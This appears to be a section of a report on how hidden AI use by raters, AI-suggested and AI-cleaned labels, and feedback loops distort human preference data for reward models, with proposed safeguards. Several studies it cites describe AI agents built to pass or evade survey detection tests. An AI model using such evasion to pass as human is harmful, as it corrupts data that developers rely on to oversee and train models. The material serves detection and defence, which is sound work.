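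Asking raters to confirm their choices may not help much. In an experiment with 50 people, Wu sometimes showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. They had to rely on memory because they could no longer see the two answers side by side, but raters would also have to rely on memory if a confirmation page showed only the chosen answer.

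### How many raters and respondents use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first well-known estimate of AI use among crowd workers. The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize text. Using the workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to spot AI text, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Summarizing is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, and the researchers cautioned against applying the figure to other tasks.

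Forbidding AI reduces its use but doesn't end it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Veselovsky's team in which up to 24% of workers used a model after the researchers asked them not to. In the paper's own pilot study on the survey platform Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying doesn't prove AI use, but one participant's answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

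A chatbot can now also take a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which survey companies use to weed out careless people and simple bots. Its answers fit an invented person's age, income and education. This shows that a coherent, attentive set of answers no longer proves that a person gave them. It doesn't show how often anyone uses such a tool, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the AI never had to create an account on a managed platform and keep it going without detection. They also want researchers to separate people who get help with their answers from programs that answer alone. (One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

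In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the best count so far of likely AI respondents. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that people almost always passed and ordinary agents often failed. They then ran the survey on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Mechanical Turk. Among the people tested in person it was 2.4%, which was not reliably different from Prolific's figure. Mechanical Turk, by far the worst source, said it would take no new customers from the end of July 2026.

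Another study found much less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study, and Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't check the detector. The two studies used different tests, and someone who pastes in text might fail one and pass the other. Both found that results varied greatly by platform, which is useful for anyone buying human feedback to know.

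Suspect answers can also change a survey's results. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. Removing the suspect responses from the service with the most failures lowered its average from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the rating people gave in person. However, people who have AI take their surveys may sincerely approve of doing so, in which case some of the removed ratings were real opinions.

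None of these studies measured AI use among people who compare answers for reward models, so the 30% in the example is not an estimate of it. The actual rate could be lower, because a comparison takes only a click, or higher, because reading two long answers carefully is tedious. AI use would also be harder to detect, because the most effective of the five tests relies on how people type, and a rater can ask a chatbot which answer is better and click on it without typing anything into the survey.

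### Models that suggest and clean labels

Developers can also bring AI into human feedback themselves, by having people review a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on 200 passages from community discussions in New York about vaccines and local services. Annotators marked the themes each passage raised, some without AI and others after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. Majority decisions matched 40% of the suggestions when annotators worked without AI, and 81% to 87% when they had seen the suggestions. Annotators who saw the suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident.

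When annotators saw suggestions, the number of passages labeled with one theme, that people had based their decision about vaccination on data, rose from 4 to 19. An official reading the assisted results would think that many more residents had relied on data. The suggestions may have helped annotators notice a theme they had overlooked, so some of the change could be an improvement. But when Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although its answers were the same, so such labels can't serve as an independent test.

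AI can do similar damage when developers use it to clean a dataset. *Clean First, Align Later*, a 2025 benchmark, compares several ways to do this. An AI judge can score both answers in each pair, or six existing reward models can vote on which answer is better. The software then removes or flips the human labels that disagree. This works well if the disagreements are mistakes. But suppose 60 of 100 people chose a plain draft over a polished one, and the AI judge scores polished writing higher. The polished draft wins if the software deletes at least 21 of those 60 labels as errors, or flips at least 11.

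How much to trust a model's corrections depends on the subject. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that labels from a language model matched human ones 75% of the time when the right answer was uncontroversial and 63% when it was a matter of taste. It also describes models as more reliable than human annotators for mathematics and code, because the annotators may not be able to solve the problems. That reasoning doesn't apply when a resident chooses between two drafts of her own letter.

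A reward model trained on unedited human labels can still learn the wrong preferences if it exaggerates a small pattern in those labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models for biases toward features such as length and found that their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. The tests targeted known weaknesses, so the rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

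### Feedback in users' own words

People also give feedback without being asked. If the mother replies "you left out the bit about college", she tells the developer more than she would by clicking on draft A. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such replies in two large collections of real conversations. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was a poor guide to quality, because some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request. Models trained on answers that took the feedback into account did better on short questions but not on long, complex ones.

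Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest and that the usual way of evaluating it is at fault. They had a larger and a smaller model revise answers that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it.

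They then gave both revisions to an AI judge, looking only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. The judge chose the corrected answer in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain because human checkers often disagreed with the software that decided whether an answer had been fixed. In a more controlled test, the researchers planted the errors themselves, for example by changing an instruction that deleted inactive users into one that deleted all users. Human checkers agreed well with the software in this test, and the judge still chose the larger model's corrected answer only 55% of the time.

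Part of the explanation may be that models miss the same problems when they judge as when they write. As a judge, the larger model picked the right answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. If a developer uses an AI judge to choose which feedback to learn from, the judge may therefore discard complaints about the problems it misses.

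Showing the judge what the user said helps. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, a reward model preferred the answer based on the user's feedback only 19% of the time when it wasn't shown that feedback, and 48% of the time when it was. Similarly, a judge shown only the mother's two finished letters can't detect that one of them dropped something she cared about.

### AI feedback by design

Some developers openly replace human raters with a model. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes principles, and a model first criticizes and revises its own answers according to them. An AI evaluator then picks one answer from each pair, and those choices train the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the probability that a person would prefer an answer with the probability that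 an AI would.

Mathematically, this is the same substitution as in the polished-drafts example, taken to 100%, but here the developer knows about it. The developer can read the principles, compare the AI's choices with people's, and change the instructions if the AI rewards polish. When chatbot use is hidden, the chatbot's preferences enter the data without anyone deciding that they should, and the developer believes the data reflects human opinion.

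There is a good case that openly AI-generated feedback can match human feedback or do better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 comparison, trained models each way and had people judge the results against a baseline model that had learned from example answers but not from feedback. For summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless for the model trained on AI feedback and 76% for the one trained on human feedback. Both methods led to longer summaries than the baseline's, which may have swayed the judges, but that can't explain why the two methods scored about the same.

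AI feedback is also far cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the review, puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 to more than $10 and that of an AI comparison at under a cent. A developer could also give the AI evaluator a written principle to choose whichever draft keeps the sender's conditions and adds no demands. An evaluator that followed this reliably would always pick the mother's draft A, while human raters who skimmed the letters might often choose the more impressive one.

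A principle can cover only what its writer thought of, though, so no one can learn from it that riders of one bus route have started to want something new. A judge's ratings may also be consistent but not match what people like. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that models associated with engaging answers with those of answers that engaged users on real platforms, and found that the models may give too much weight to explicit logical presentation. Engagement is a doubtful measure of quality, but it does come from people.

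The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise and little bias, and AI data is the opposite. In terms of the two examples, human errors are mostly like random flips, while AI errors mostly lean one way. Human data that contains hidden AI answers is both noisy and biased, and it costs as much as genuine human data.

### When a model's habits return as human preference

If the reward model wrongly learns that people want polished drafts, the next chatbot will write more of them. Raters who ask a chatbot for help will get advice from a model with the same bias, and users will choose between two polished drafts. Their choices will then look like further evidence that people want polish. Even an honest rater can't correct this, because neither draft is plain.

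Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, built a mathematical model of such a loop. In each round, a generative model offers several items, a simulated user chooses among them using a version of the formula above, and the model trains on the chosen items. The user's taste then moves slightly toward whatever the model now produces. The developer can also mix in reference data that doesn't depend on the model:

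next output = (1 − η) × reference data + η × current output reweighted by users' choices

Here η is the share of training data that comes from the loop. If η is 1, small early advantages grow until one kind of item takes over. This happened in an experiment with an image generator that started with about 10% airplanes. When the simulated user initially liked airplanes, they made up more than 95% of the images after 20 rounds. When the user initially liked cats, the model drifted toward cats instead. A developer who looked only at the last round would see that the model and the user agreed perfectly, but couldn't tell that they would have agreed on something else if the user had started with a different preference.

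Reference data can break the loop, but it may take a lot. With 90% real images in each round, the proportions stayed nearly even from either start. With 50%, four of the less favored kinds ended at 6% to 8% of the output, down from about 10%. The paper proves that the starting point stops mattering when η is small enough. Even for users who barely distinguish between items, this condition requires more than 83% reference data, and for users as choosy as those in the experiment, it requires practically 100%. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the results show that much less reference data can work. However, the experiment used simulated users and images, so it doesn't show what share would be enough for a chatbot.

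*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews more encouraging findings that even a small reserve of real data can steady a model trained on its own output, and that adding new data to the old works better than replacing the old data. Suppose each round adds a batch as large as the original human data. If the developer keeps everything, human data still makes up a tenth of the total after nine rounds. If each batch replaces the last, the human data is gone after the first round. But this research is mainly about preventing models from losing variety or quality, and a tenth might be enough for that while still being too little to keep a 60–40 preference from reversing.

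Fresh labels also can't recover people's earlier tastes once those tastes have changed. Suppose 60% of people prefer plain drafts, but each new generation of chatbots writes only polished ones, and a tenth of those who still prefer plain drafts switch. The share falls to 54% after one generation and 48.6% after two. From then on, most honest labels from real people would favor polish, even if developers removed every AI-written label. Whether this counts as a loss is debatable, as it was for the tenant who came to want compensation after his chatbot suggested it. People are entitled to change their minds, but a developer shouldn't cite the result as proof that they wanted polished drafts all along.

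Some evidence of this kind of loop comes from outside simulations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the variety of ideas in real chatbot conversations fell around the release of new model versions, and presents this as partial support for its theory. Users may also have changed what they used the chatbots for at those times, so it isn't clear how much the models' influence contributed to the drop.

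### Safeguards for feedback data

The most useful safeguard is to record where each label came from. Developers could mark each label as given by a person alone, by a person who had seen a model's suggestion, or by a model. They should let raters admit to using AI without losing pay, because the threat of punishment gives raters a reason to hide it. The developer in the example could have set aside the 30% of labels that came from AI if they had been marked.

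If raters are going to see a model's suggestion, they should commit to their own answer first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order when people and models labeled text together, and the model still caught some cases that annotators had overlooked. This order saves little time because people do the whole task before they get any help, but Schroeder and colleagues' annotators didn't save any time either.

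Developers need to change their checks for hidden AI use regularly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an expert who knew the tests and could practice on them built an agent that the tests never caught, while agents built without that knowledge always failed. The successful agent cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1, which would deter most cheats for now. Developers should also try each test on people they have met in person, since people often failed some of the 12 tests. For the most important comparisons, they can pay for supervised sessions. Rilla and colleagues warn that recording people on video raises privacy concerns, and that overemphasizing AI can make participants suspicious and change how they behave.

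Filtering out inconsistent raters is risky. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent people from one dataset changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Careless raters may have distorted the original verdicts, or the filter may have removed people who found the questions hard for good reasons. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a subtler method, which estimates how attentive each user is from their pattern of choices between two models' answers. But someone who lets a chatbot make every choice could look both consistent and attentive, so either filter might keep the AI labels and discard a tired human's.

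Developers should therefore keep a random, unfiltered sample of comparisons that verified people label without AI. They can use it to correct AI labels in bulk, much as a county can correct its triage totals by reading a random sample of letters. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that such a correction works better than simply mixing human and AI labels. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) tested the idea on image generators with 1,250 human-labeled pairs. Results improved slightly as the researchers added up to about 39,000 machine-labeled pairs. With 99,000, results got worse, though less so than with an uncorrected method. At the textbook's prices, 1,250 human comparisons would cost from about $1,250 to more than $12,500, which most developers can afford.

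The same sample can serve as a reference for testing. Wu found that statistical tests could detect wrong labels even at a rate of 10%, but the tests required training several models or comparing with data known to be clean. Developers should track both accuracy and the gap between scores, and look at close calls separately. They can also write pairs of answers that differ only in length or polish and check whether the reward model prefers one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests adding such pairs to the training data to counteract the bias.

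Raters also need a better form, because a choice between A and B doesn't let them answer "no real difference", "both left out my condition" or "I don't know". Offering these answers and asking for a short reason would separate mild preferences from firm ones and show when a rater is judging something the developer hadn't considered. Some pairs should include an answer the current model would be unlikely to write, such as the sender's own note with only the spelling corrected. If people often choose it over the polished draft, the developer learns of a preference that comparing two polished drafts would not have revealed.

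Finally, developers should keep the original feedback, with its date, after they have cleaned or summarized it. People can then read a random sample of what the software removed and see whether it was noise or included complaints that the software misinterpreted. With older labels, they can also check whether tastes changed before or after a new chatbot came out.
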